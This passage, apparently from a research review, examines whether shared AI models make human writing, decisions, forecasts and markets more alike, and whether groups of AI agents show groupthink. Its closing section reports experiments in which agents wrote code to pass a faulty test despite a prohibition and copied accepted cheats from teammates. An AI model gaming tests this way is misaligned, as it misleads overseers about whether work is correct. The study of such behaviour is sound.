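| Holzner and colleagues, without their most extreme result | 0.66 | 74% |
| Holzner and colleagues, all six results | 0.86 | 81% |

At 0.33, nobody could reliably tell from one story whether its writer had used AI. The effect would show up only across many stories.

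The larger estimate has a much weaker basis. It combines six results from four studies with 1,017 participants, and those results vary far more than chance would explain. One study also seems out of place because it compared stories by 60 models with stories by people, rather than comparing people who had AI with people who did not. Doshi and Hauser's experiment supplied two of the six results. The range of 95 scores on a bell curve is usually about five standard deviations, so by a rough calculation their writers' stories became about half a standard deviation more alike, which is between the two meta-analyses' estimates.

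The kind of task probably explains some of the gap too. de Rooij and Biskjaer found stronger effects when the task limited what people could sensibly suggest than in open tests of imagination, such as listing unusual uses for an object. All six of Holzner and colleagues' results come from stories, research proposals or business concepts rather than open tests.

The estimate of 0.33 is more reliable because it is based on 19 studies, and de Rooij and Biskjaer found no sign that unpublished null results had inflated it. Holzner and colleagues had too few results to check for this. They reported a larger loss of variety among academics than among laypeople, but they had only six results to split into groups, so this difference may well be due to chance.

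Holzner and colleagues had more evidence on the benefit to individuals. Across 21 results, people with AI produced work that was 0.27 standard deviations more creative. Laypeople gained most, while academics and business people had no detectable gain. An organization that gives AI to its specialists might therefore lose variety without getting better ideas.

The instructions people give the AI also seem to matter. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the American electoral college. They used three instructions, ranging from a simple request to improve the essay to specific directions such as adding counterarguments. The variance in scores for how well the essays held together fell by 70 to 78 percent. But scores for how many perspectives the essays considered became more varied, and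 specific instructions also made the depth of argument more varied.

No students took part in the rewriting, so the study cannot show what they would have accepted or changed. Another model scored the essays, and more varied scores for perspectives don't mean that the essays contained different perspectives. One essay might give a single argument against the electoral college and another five, but the class is no more original if every essay with five gives the same five.

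### Writing outside the laboratory

In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) looked for convergence in about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 computer science paper abstracts from 2018 onwards. For each month, they measured how much the texts varied in writing complexity. This variation declined in all three collections after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

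The three declines are not equally convincing. Variation in the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT appeared, then fell faster. Variation in the news articles dropped as soon as ChatGPT appeared, and newsrooms are unlikely to have adopted it quickly enough to cause that. Sourati and colleagues used software to estimate how much of the text was AI-written, then tested whether this share predicted later falls in variation. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for the news. The Reddit test estimated about 40 coefficients from 63 months of data, so it could easily have picked up a chance pattern.

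In a second, better-controlled test, three models polished texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed. The variance in complexity fell by 21 to 50 percent, depending on the model and the texts. A 50 percent fall in variance means that texts are typically about 29 percent closer to the average. Judging by embeddings, most of the rewritten texts kept nearly the same meaning.

The rewriting makes wording more similar but leaves the ideas largely unchanged. It can still do harm, because wording carries information about the writer. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that after the rewriting, software was six percentage points less accurate at identifying writers' personal characteristics. Such rewriting could also make it harder for a psychologist to find signs of depression in a patient's writing.

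By contrast, *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) concludes that prose did not become more alike in papers from CHI, the largest conference on how people interact with computers. The study analysed all 14,262 papers from 44 years of the conference, and compared those from 2021 to 2023 with those from 2024 to 2026, the first that could have been written with widely available AI tools. Its main measure of vocabulary variety rose by 19 percent.

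However, that measure reflects how varied the words are within each paper. If every author starts using the same 500 extra words, each paper's vocabulary becomes more varied, but the papers become more alike. Kosch and colleagues used a more relevant measure, the share of four-word phrases that appear in more than one paper. It averaged 0.39 percent from 2009 to 2020, rose to between 0.42 and 0.45 percent from 2021 to 2025, and returned to 0.39 percent in 2026. AI is not a good explanation for the rise, which began before ChatGPT existed and ended when AI use was probably at its highest.

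The best evidence on the content of online discussion is also a null result. Liu (2026) repeated the Reddit analysis on all six million comments with a measure that holds length constant. The shift among conservatives was now 0.13 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero, and *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* withdrew the earlier claim about them.

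Liu also tried more than two thousand other dates as the supposed turning point. The difference between conservatives and liberals at ChatGPT's release was larger than at about 60 percent of these dates, so it was not unusual. Conservatives and liberals did grow more similar to each other between 2019 and 2022, but that was before ChatGPT could have played any part.

Liu's result doesn't contradict the finding by Sourati and colleagues. Both studies used Reddit, but Liu measured the meaning of political comments, while Sourati and colleagues measured the style of stories. People may also be less likely to use AI for a quick political reply than for a story. Since Liu did not measure how many commenters used AI, the null result applies to the two forums as a whole, not to the commenters who used ChatGPT.

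### Decisions and opinions

Chess provides a rare record of decisions that many people made after consulting the same AI. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) studied 52,251 players on the free chess website Lichess. After a game, players can ask the chess program Stockfish to point out better moves. Stockfish is far stronger than any human, and everyone on the site gets advice from the same program, so the site is a clear case of AI monoculture.

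Players who had asked for more AI analysis varied less as a group in how they opened their games. The AI may not be the cause, because players who study their games may already prefer the standard openings. A sudden ban or a long outage would be a better test, since players would lose the AI without choosing to. Riedl and Bogert had neither, so they used 42 updates to the website. The release notes mentioned the analysis feature for 24 of these updates and other changes for the remaining 18.

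They compared the variety of openings in the 15 days before and after each update. Variety fell by 0.14 standard deviations after updates to the analysis feature and rose by 0.19 after other updates. It hardly changed before and after 100 randomly chosen dates. With 30-day periods, the fall after analysis updates was larger, at 0.27.

This is the best evidence that, outside experiments, a shared AI makes people's decisions more alike, but it is not conclusive. The 15-day result is barely statistically significant, and sorting updates by whether their release notes mention "analysis" is a rough method. The argument also depends on the assumption that these updates led players to use the AI more.

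Players lost some variety, and once Riedl and Bogert adjusted for motivation, feedback from the AI had no average effect on how accurately people played. The loss of variety does not itself mean that players chose badly, since many players can choose the same good opening without making a mistake.

Opinions are even closer to the judgments that concerned Janis. Kosch and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which 1,506 people wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side of a debate. The assistant changed both what people wrote and what they later said they believed. If many people used an assistant with the same slant, their opinions could shift in the same direction without their talking to each other. But the researchers gave this assistant its slant on purpose, so the experiment shows that a shared assistant can have this effect but doesn't measure how often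 ordinary assistants do.

### Does the similarity outlast AI use?

The chess results suggest that the loss of variety persists when people aren't using the AI, which would make it harder to reverse. Players get Stockfish's analysis after a game and choose their next opening by themselves, but the more analysis a player had asked for, the more likely they were to repeat an opening from their last five games. De Rooij and Biskjaer also cautiously report signs that similarity may continue after people stop working with AI.

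Words typical of an AI can spread into people's speech even when they are not using it. Kosch and colleagues cite a study by Yakura and colleagues, which found that words typical of ChatGPT became more common in unscripted academic conversation on podcasts after ChatGPT was released. The speakers may have picked up the words from ChatGPT or from other people who had.

Relying on the same AI models could create a feedback loop. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) argues that models mirror the dominant patterns in their training data, and that people converge further as they rely on the same models. Developers then train new models on what those people write.

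People who write without AI determine whether such a loop levels off. Suppose 20 percent of texts about time compare it to a river, and a model trained on them makes the comparison 1.5 times as often, or 30 percent of the time. If people write half of all new texts with the model, the overall share rises to 25 percent. The next model trains on those texts and makes the comparison 37.5 percent of the time. If people writing without AI continue to make it 20 percent of the time, the overall share rises more slowly with each model and never passes 40 percent. But if they make the comparison as often as they encounter it in what they read, the share grows by a quarter with each new model and reaches 61 percent after five.

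*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu et al., 2025) argues that a loop of this kind could entrench people's beliefs, including false ones. The paper tests the idea in simulations and on records of real conversations with GPT models. Diversity in those conversations fell suddenly after new versions were released and stayed lower.

A feedback loop could explain that pattern, but so could the release of a new version by itself. The new version may answer differently or attract different users, which would change what people write that day even if nothing they wrote earlier affected its training. To show a loop, researchers would have to trace a belief from a model to its users, from their writing into the next model's training data, and then back to users in a stronger form. Liu's experience with Reddit is also a reason to check whether diversity fell just as sharply on dates when no new version came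 out.

The word "delve" is a small test of the loop. Its frequency in the CHI papers rose ninefold, from 0.07 per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 by 2026. If models simply amplified whatever people had been writing, it should have kept rising as newer models learned from such papers. Kosch and colleagues think the most likely reason for the fall is that newer models stopped overusing the word after it became widely known as a sign of AI writing.

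"Underscore" rose too, from 0.12 to 0.83 over the same two years, but it kept rising, to 1.23 in 2026. Developers can evidently break the loop for some habits, but "delve" was easy to notice and harmless to remove. A false belief would be harder to correct this way, because people who had learned it from a model might not see anything wrong with it.

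## Have organizations using the same AI made the same mistakes in practice?

Researchers and regulators have not documented a case in which several organizations misjudged the same thing because they relied on the same AI model. They have looked for shared AI mistakes in forecasting, commercial AI systems and financial markets, and have found models that make the same mistakes and some signs that small investors trade more alike when ChatGPT is working.

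### How concentrated is AI use?

A few companies supply most of the AI that businesses use, but most large businesses buy from more than one of them. Morning Consult surveyed 3,003 American managers in July for *The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). The table shows what share said their organization had approved or was using each platform, and what share said it had one main platform for the whole organization.

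| | 5,000 or more employees | 1,000 to 4,999 employees | Businesses of all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | 73% | 82% | 45% |
| Google Gemini | 47% | 74% | 55% |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | 44% | 72% | 48% |
| One main platform | 27% | 31% | 18% |

Other sources show a similar pattern at large companies. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in OpenAI, surveyed 100 technology chiefs at such companies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*, 78 percent of the companies used OpenAI's models in production and 44 percent used Anthropic's. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that in the same survey, 81 percent were using or testing models from three or more families, up from 68 percent a year earlier. The login company Okta found that most of its business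 customers used more than one AI platform in June 2026, but it counts products such as Microsoft 365, which people can open without using any AI.

Spending records show less variety. In April 2026, 34.4 percent of businesses using the expense service Ramp paid Anthropic and 32.3 percent paid OpenAI, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, puts the share paying both at 16 percent, up from 8 percent a year earlier. If that overlap held in April, about two-thirds of the businesses that paid either company paid only one of them. Some of these may also have used Copilot or Gemini.

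Counting platforms can overstate variety. A company that uses both Copilot and ChatGPT may have only one source of errors, because Microsoft originally built Copilot on OpenAI's models. Customers of one supplier may also run different versions of its models, so counting suppliers can understate variety. According to *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a16z's account of its own survey, 46 percent of OpenAI's customers had GPT-5.2 in production, while many still used earlier models.

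Using several models doesn't protect a company from a shared mistake unless someone compares their answers. About half of the large companies in Morning Consult's survey kept a small set of approved tools for different needs. If two rival insurers use the same model to write code and the same second model to assess claims, an error in the second model could still affect claims at both companies. These surveys show how many organizations could share an error, but not how many ask the same model the same question and act on the answer.

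### Outages, security flaws and misjudgments

Organizations that share a supplier can fail together without misjudging anything. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that caused computer failures around the world, including at banks and payment services. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) cites this as a precedent for an outage of an important AI model, which might leave many firms unable to make urgent payments. It also warns that a security flaw in a widely used model could expose many firms to the same attack.

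A shared misjudgment, by contrast, can go unnoticed because everything appears to be working. Suppose ten banks use the same model to assess borrowers, and it underrates the risk of lending to restaurants. The banks keep making these loans, and each may be reassured to see its competitors doing the same. They see a problem only when restaurants start to default, and even then they may blame the economy rather than the model.

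Some warnings about AI suppliers are mainly about outages. European Central Bank research published in November 2026 found that a small group of AI providers could expose financial firms to shared risks even if the firms used AI for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*. An outage would hit both a bank that uses a model to detect fraud and one that uses it to manage investments, while a bad investment judgment would hit only the second. ESRB (2025), a report for the European Union's systemic risk board, lists dependence on a few providers and the use of similar models as separate dangers, and ranks the first higher.

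Regulators could also miss a shared misjudgment. The Bank of England notes that firms use AI inside many internal processes, so its effects may not show up in the data that regulators usually watch. In April 2025 the Bank said it might collect reports of AI-related incidents in future. The lack of a documented case is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened.

### Did AI errors reach human forecasters?

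Forecasts are useful for studying shared misjudgments because they can eventually be checked against what happened. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Theodor Spiro used 568 yes-or-no questions, resolved between 2019 and 2025, from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each read a question with its background and gave a probability. The error was this probability minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no. A forecast of 0.7 had an error of −0.3 if the event happened and 0.7 if it did not.

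The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82. Gemini's errors had a correlation of about 0.75 with GPT-4o's and 0.74 with Claude's, so the average for the three pairs was 0.77. The models may have learned some of the outcomes in training, so Spiro recalculated the average without 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The new average was 0.78.

These correlations are less impressive than they look, because every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 0.5 to everything would have a correlation of 1, although neither would have shown any particular blind spot. Even random guesses produce a high figure. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters each pick a number between 0 and 1 at random. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the guesses have a variance of 0.083, so:

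correlation of errors = variance of outcomes / (variance of outcomes + variance of guesses) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75

The models did much better than random guessing, with average squared errors between 0.16 and 0.18, but the problem remains. Two well-calibrated forecasters could each have an average squared error of 0.17 and have nothing in common in their forecasts except that both tend to be higher for events that go on to happen. If half of the events happened, their errors would have a correlation of about 0.68. This is only a rough baseline because the models were not perfectly calibrated, but it accounts for most of the 0.77.

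It also weakens the comparison with people. Spiro took the human range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research rather than calculating it for the same 568 questions. The baseline also depends on accuracy, because the outcome makes up less of a good forecaster's error. The combined Metaculus forecast had an average squared error of 0.084, and for two forecasters that accurate, the same calculation gives a baseline of only 0.34. A fair test would compare the models with individual people of similar accuracy on the same questions.

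Because the three models' errors are highly correlated, averaging their forecasts would not help much. By the formula for averages, they are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. But much of the error they share may be uncertainty about the future that no forecaster could remove. All three models also overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias than the correlation.

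Spiro then tested whether such errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. For each, he compared the last Metaculus forecast before November with the first one after 1 February 2023. Forecasts tended to move towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20, but they also moved towards the eventual outcome, as they should when news comes in. After Spiro adjusted for this, a model answer 10 points above the earlier human forecast was associated with a rise of about a quarter of a point in the human forecast, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

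This is weak evidence that people were unaffected. If the models influenced forecasts by that much, the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting it. Spiro estimates that 500 questions would be enough for a reliable test, but the paper's standard error implies about 1,300. The timing is an even bigger problem. The second forecast typically came soon after ChatGPT's release, before anyone could have consulted the three models Spiro tested, which came out in 2024. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and the site's combined forecast is a median, which barely moves if a few people copy an AI.

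Spiro's last test suggests that models may have learned some of their bias from people. Before ChatGPT came out, people overestimated the chance of technology events by 25.0 points, compared with 24.9 for the models. Across five topics, the human and AI biases had a correlation of 0.87. On questions resolved after ChatGPT came out, the correlation was −0.28, but some topics had only six or eight such questions, and the change could easily be due to chance. If models did learn their biases from people, someone who consults one may mistake a repetition of their own bias for independent support.

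### Audits of commercial systems

The best-known audit of AI products already on the market, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups et al., 2023), predates the current models. It examined three systems each for text, images and speech, sold between 2020 and 2022 by companies such as Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, with predictions on a total of 1.7 million items. The researchers compared how often all three systems were right or all three were wrong with how often that would happen if their errors were independent.

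*When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (Stanford HAI, 2023) found that, in every setting studied, systems succeeded together or failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. When one system improved, the improvement tended to help people the other systems already served well. Suppose three speech systems each misunderstand 10 percent of speakers, and all three misunderstand the same 4 percent. If one system halves its errors, but only for speakers another system already understood, all three still misunderstand that 4 percent.

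Some items are hard for any system, so even unrelated systems would fail together more often than independence predicts. Skin disease allowed a better comparison, because three models and two dermatologists had judged the same 656 images. The models' results coincided more than independence predicted for darker skin and slightly less for lighter skin. The dermatologists showed no such difference, so harder images are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Difficulty does explain part of the pattern, because the dermatologists' mistakes partly predicted where the models would fail together.

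The audit shows that commercial products shared errors, but not that their customers made the same bad decisions. Toups said the team did not know where companies were using the systems or who the users were. The researchers also did not know what data the developers had used to train the systems, so they could not tell whether shared training data caused the shared errors.

Most of the theory about people rejected by every decision-maker concerns hiring and lending, which the audit did not cover. Kim and colleagues simulated a hiring market using real models but no real employers. An audit of actual hiring would have to follow the same applicants across several employers and record which tool each employer used. It would also need a measure of who could have done the job, but employers rarely learn how well the people they rejected would have performed.

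### Warnings about herding in finance

Financial regulators have given some of the clearest warnings about AI monoculture. The Bank of England says a flaw in widely used models or data could lead many banks to misprice credit, as banks collectively did before 2008. It also says investors using similar AI could buy the same assets and then sell them at the same time in a crisis. In June 2026 its deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, warned that AI agents could cause a "market meltdown" by all reacting to a signal in the same way, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026).

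Such selling would do the most damage among investors who trade with borrowed money, because falling prices can force them to sell. *Global economic pressure points call for policy discipline* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements' summary of its annual report, warns that highly indebted hedge funds are playing a growing role in government debt markets. The warning is about borrowing, not AI, but if those funds also came to use similar AI models, a shared mistake could spread further.

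The Bank of England was describing what might happen. In April 2025 it judged that banks' use of AI to manage credit risk was still at an early stage overall, and that autonomous AI trading did not seem widespread. Banks that used AI in lending often relied on older techniques such as decision trees, not foundation models. Use has since grown, and nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks now use generative AI, though most uses of AI in finance still involve limited autonomy, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). A bank that uses a model to summarize documents is much less exposed to shared mistakes than one that lets it approve loans.

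AI could also make markets more stable. The Bank of England notes that better analysis might help firms avoid being caught out by falling prices, and that fund managers could use AI to give each client a more individual portfolio. Competition also gives investors a reason to differ. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) predicts that profits disappear faster when many funds find the same pattern. In its model, a trading signal that once took five to seven years to lose half its value takes less than 18 months in a crowded market. Funds would then have good reason to look for new signals, although the paper also predicts an efficient but fragile market.

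Sabkha and Jbir (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Herding and Systemic Fragility in Financial Markets*, find a similar trade-off. Higher AI adoption was associated with less financial stress in normal times, but with stronger collective movements among investors in periods of stress. This association across the financial system does not show that particular firms consulted the same model and reached the same wrong conclusion.

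### What happened when ChatGPT went down

Outages provide better evidence because investors do not choose when they happen. Cheng, Lin and Zhao studied eight ChatGPT outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023. Chong reports in *Generative AI and the stock market* that trading volume fell by roughly 10 percent. The fall began about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret information rather than to place orders. The fall was larger for companies with news that day and among professional investors.

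That study shows that investors relied on ChatGPT, but not that doing so led them to make the same mistakes. It also suggests that trading with ChatGPT's help made share prices reflect more information in the long run, which is fairly encouraging.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) comes closest to observing AI herding. The paper examines 2,340 stocks popular with retail investors, who trade with their own money, during 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024. It compares each stock in every five-minute period of an outage with the same stock at the same time of day on the previous five trading days. The number of retail trades fell by 6.3 percent during outages.

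Prices also moved together less during ChatGPT outages. A single common pattern explained 11.4 percent of the variation in five-minute price changes across the market, down from 17.0 percent when ChatGPT was working. Market-wide volatility fell by 27.5 percent, while volatility specific to individual companies fell by only 12.1 percent. We would expect this if ChatGPT had been leading many small investors to the same view, so that their errors added up instead of cancelling.

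Investors who trade the same way aren't making a mistake if they are all responding correctly to the same news, so he checked what prices did after retail investors traded heavily in one direction. When ChatGPT was working, prices kept falling for about 15 minutes after heavy selling but recovered within three days, which he takes as a sign that investors had overreacted. The pattern was weaker for companies with plenty of recent news, perhaps because ChatGPT gave more varied answers when it had more information to draw on.

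But He's results for buying suggest the opposite. When ChatGPT was working, prices tended to rise after heavy buying and did not fall back within five days, whereas during outages they fell back within three. ChatGPT may therefore have made retail selling less well informed and retail buying better informed. Twenty-one outages is also a small sample for conclusions about the whole market.

The study has no data on who used ChatGPT, what they asked or what it told them. Some of its measures are also indirect. It uses unexpectedly high trading volume as a sign that investors disagree, but volume can rise for other reasons. The study is reasonable evidence that a shared AI can make small investors act alike, but weaker evidence that it makes them wrong. It does not test whether banks or fund managers herd.

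Other research suggests more favourable explanations for investors becoming more alike. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) reports that retail investors' trades around earnings calls have come to resemble those of professionals since ChatGPT came out. Amateurs who learn to read earnings reports properly will trade more like one another, which is an improvement. A researcher interviewed by CUHK Business School argues that AI mostly reflects the market's existing mood instead of driving trades independently. That could explain why AI answers and share prices move together on an ordinary day, but not why trading changes when ChatGPT suddenly stops working.

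AI traders might also act alike without sharing a foundation model. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, found that simulated investors based on Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, were highly coordinated. If real trading programs did the same, checking which company supplied a bank's model would not reveal all of the risk.

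### Models that make different mistakes

AI models differ in accuracy, so the less accurate ones must make some mistakes that the others avoid. Even among Spiro's three models, whose errors were highly correlated, Gemini overestimated the chance of events by 14 percentage points on average and Claude by 7.

If every chatbot got the same questions, ChatGPT must have been right on at least 70 percent of the questions that Claude got wrong, so a voter who checked Claude's answer against ChatGPT's would have had a good chance of noticing a problem. The gap between Copilot and ChatGPT is also striking because Copilot was built on OpenAI's models. Products with related models can evidently make different mistakes, perhaps because they search the web differently or follow different instructions.

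## Do groups of AI agents show groupthink themselves?

AI agents that work as a team read one another's answers, so one agent's mistake can change another's answer. This differs from a voter checking Claude's answer against ChatGPT's, where neither answer influenced the other. Teams of agents reach false agreement, and some experiments closely resemble Janis's or Vaughan's cases. But much of the agreement exists before any discussion, and the rest often depends on a sentence in the agents' instructions.

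### Answers before and after discussion

A team of agents can reach a false consensus in two ways. Agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake before they communicate, and different models' errors often overlap too. Or some agents may start out right and change their answers after seeing the others'. An experiment can only tell these apart if it records what each agent answers alone.

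Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had teams of three to seven agents debate questions. The agents first answered alone, then saw one another's answers and explanations and could revise their own for up to four more rounds. The table shows how the debates turned out across six sets of questions.

| | Team wrong at the end | Team right at the end |
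|---|---|---|
| Majority wrong before discussion | 40.6% | 20.7% |
| Majority right before discussion | 3.6% | 35.0% |

When a team ended up wrong, its majority had started out wrong about 92 percent of the time. Discussion raised the overall share of right answers from 39 to 56 percent, but lowered it from 70.5 to 61.5 percent on ethics questions. Teams overrode a correct minority in 13.5 percent of debates and adopted the minority's answer in only 5.8 percent.

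A model may change its answer whenever it reconsiders, so comparing its answers before and after it sees those of other agents is not quite enough to measure conformity. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), five copies of GPT-4o each answered 4,900 exam questions alone. They all agreed on 79 percent of the questions, so any errors there were shared from the start. On nearly all the others, each copy reconsidered its answer in three separate runs: by itself, after seeing the other copies' answers, and after seeing their reasoning as well. Only 63 percent of answers stayed the same when a copy reconsidered by itself, so a simple before-and-after count would have wrongly attributed many changes to conformity.

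A shared model can also affect the conclusion a group reaches. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), agents started with different evidence and positions, but the final majority generally matched the underlying model's direct answer 65 to 76 percent of the time. With two possible positions, chance would produce a match about half the time.

### Wrong majorities and group labels

In the psychologist Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, one person judged the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) adapted this design for 12 open-weight models. Each model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. If it was right, it got the question again, this time with seven invented participants all giving the same wrong answer. The researchers counted how often the model switched to that answer.

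They also varied the participants' group labels. Some models were told that they belonged to "Group Blue" and that the others were in Group Blue or Group Green. Other labels separated AI from humans, or one family of models from another. The table shows how often models conformed, averaged over the three kinds of label, next to results from a similar experiment on people by Abrams and colleagues (1990).

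| Who gave the wrong answer | Models, answer only | Models, with reasoning | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants without labels | 13.3% | 6.7% | 32% |
| The model's or person's own group | 16.7% | 8.1% | 58% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.6% | 8% |

The models followed their own group more than the other group, as people did, but the difference was much smaller. The difference mostly disappeared when models explained their reasoning before answering. The meaningless colours increased distrust the most. Models in Group Blue followed a wrong majority from Group Green only 4.2 percent of the time.

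Models and people reacted differently to an ally. In Asch's experiments, conformity fell from about 32 percent to 5.5 percent when one other person gave the right answer. When a model faced a wrong majority from its own group, an ally from that group made no difference, and an ally from the other group raised conformity to 21.4 percent. An ally makes it easier for people to disagree because they no longer have to do it alone. Being alone was evidently not why the models conformed.

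All the leading models tested in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) also conformed, but mainly to answers that resembled their own and hardly at all to very different ones. Ten other participants influenced them little more than five did. This looks more like uncertainty between two plausible answers than like giving in to a crowd.

It is unclear whether models conform more than people. Models conformed less in Soffer and colleagues' experiment, but *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that models in a group discussion followed their peers' choices more closely than people did.

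A low conformity rate isn't necessarily good either, because an agent that never changes its answer scores perfectly but can't learn from a teammate who is right. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) therefore measures both how often a model keeps a right answer when its peers are wrong and how often it accepts a right answer after making a mistake.

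### Disagreement that agents don't voice

Some people in Janis's cases lost their doubts, and others kept them but said nothing. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, looked for the same difference among agents. In every round, they asked each agent for one answer to give the team and another that they told it nobody would see. The teams worked on hidden-profile tasks, in which agents had to share clues to find the right answer. The researchers do not claim that the private answer is what a model really believes.

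Their mathematical model uses three rates. An agent whose private answer differs from the majority's gives the majority's answer in public with probability *c*. When it does so, its private answer changes too with probability *a*. Agents that state their own view may reconsider when they see disagreement, and *γ* measures how much more often this takes them from wrong to right than from right to wrong. When nearly everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the share of agents with the right answer by about

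1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*γ*

The correct minority therefore grows only if *c* is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). For example, if *a* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.6, the limit is about 0.55. A correct minority of 10 percent then grows to about 12.7 percent in the next round if agents withhold 30 percent of their disagreements, but shrinks to about 8.3 percent if they withhold 70 percent.

In the experiments, teams further above their own limit gained less from discussion, as the model predicts, although the pattern was unclear on one of the four sets of tasks. When the researchers made every agent side with the majority in public, the gain almost disappeared. Making agents state their private answers helped only one of four AI models, GPT-4o mini. The other three already gave the same answers in private as in public, so there was no hidden dissent to reveal.

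Turning reasoning off made discussion more useful in the hidden-profile tasks, but reasoning made Soffer and colleagues' models less likely to follow a wrong majority. The tasks may explain the difference. Soffer and colleagues used questions that the model could already answer alone, so reasoning could help it check the majority's answer. In a hidden profile, other agents hold the missing facts, and models that reasoned tended to share only evidence that supported their own answers.

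*Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to Harvey's Abilene paradox, in which people go along with a plan because they wrongly think the others want it. Four copies of a model each decided whether to approve, block or review a case, such as a suspicious bank transfer. In another run, they first read comments that hinted at a wrong decision without stating anyone's vote. They also guessed what the other copies had decided in private.

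The misleading comments reduced accuracy for all nine models tested, by 12.7 to 47.8 percentage points. In 10 to 47 percent of cases, depending on the model, at least three of the four copies were right without the comments but at most one was right with them. Neutral comments reduced accuracy much less for most models, but they affected Llama 3.1 8B as much as the misleading ones did, so any extra text may have distracted that model.

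The copies misjudged the majority's private decision 56 to 77 percent of the time, but this may not be why they changed their answers. Qwen 2.5 7B made the fewest such errors, yet it switched from the right decision to the suggested wrong one most often. The copies also never read one another's comments, only comments the researchers had written in advance. Four copies of one model that read the same misleading text would make the same errors even if none of them influenced the others.

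### Early agreement in failed debates

Pitre and colleagues also analyzed 3,211 failed debates that lasted more than one round. An AI model labelled the errors in each transcript, and its labels mostly matched those of human annotators. Premature consensus, in which agents agree too early or follow the majority without checking, was the second most common specific error and appeared in 59.6 percent of the failures. When coding tasks were excluded, it appeared in 71 percent of failed debates and 20 percent of successful ones.

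That difference is probably overstated, because the instructions for labelling failed debates assumed something had gone wrong, while those for successful debates did not reveal the outcome. Pitre and colleagues also labelled 152 pairs of debates in which one team got a question right and another got it wrong, this time without telling the labelling model any of the outcomes. The model found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates, split almost evenly between right and wrong answers. Early agreement may therefore be common whenever agents debate a hard question, rather than a reason they fail. Janis's critics raised the same problem about studying fiascos.

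Discussion also raised agents' stated confidence, by an average of 10.5 points in debates that ended with a wrong answer and 5.5 points in those that ended with a right one. The confidence gap between the two kinds of debate shrank from about 9 points to about 4, so low confidence became a weaker sign that the team might be wrong.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether agents pick up a forbidden practice from one another. Vaid preregistered the design and predictions of all 17 experiments before running them. The experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it took part in, and about 80 percent of them ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

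Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade code written just to pass a test. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test required.

When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code that showed whether each submission was accepted or rejected. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Some of this difference could arise because certain problems are easier to cheat on. But when Vaid put a real agent's cheat into the record, 81 of 84 agents cheated.

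Vaid considers two explanations, and there is evidence for both. The "accepted" label may act as permission. When Vaid told 68 lone agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 cheated. Of 68 agents who worked in teams, had an empty record and were not told this, 4 cheated. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

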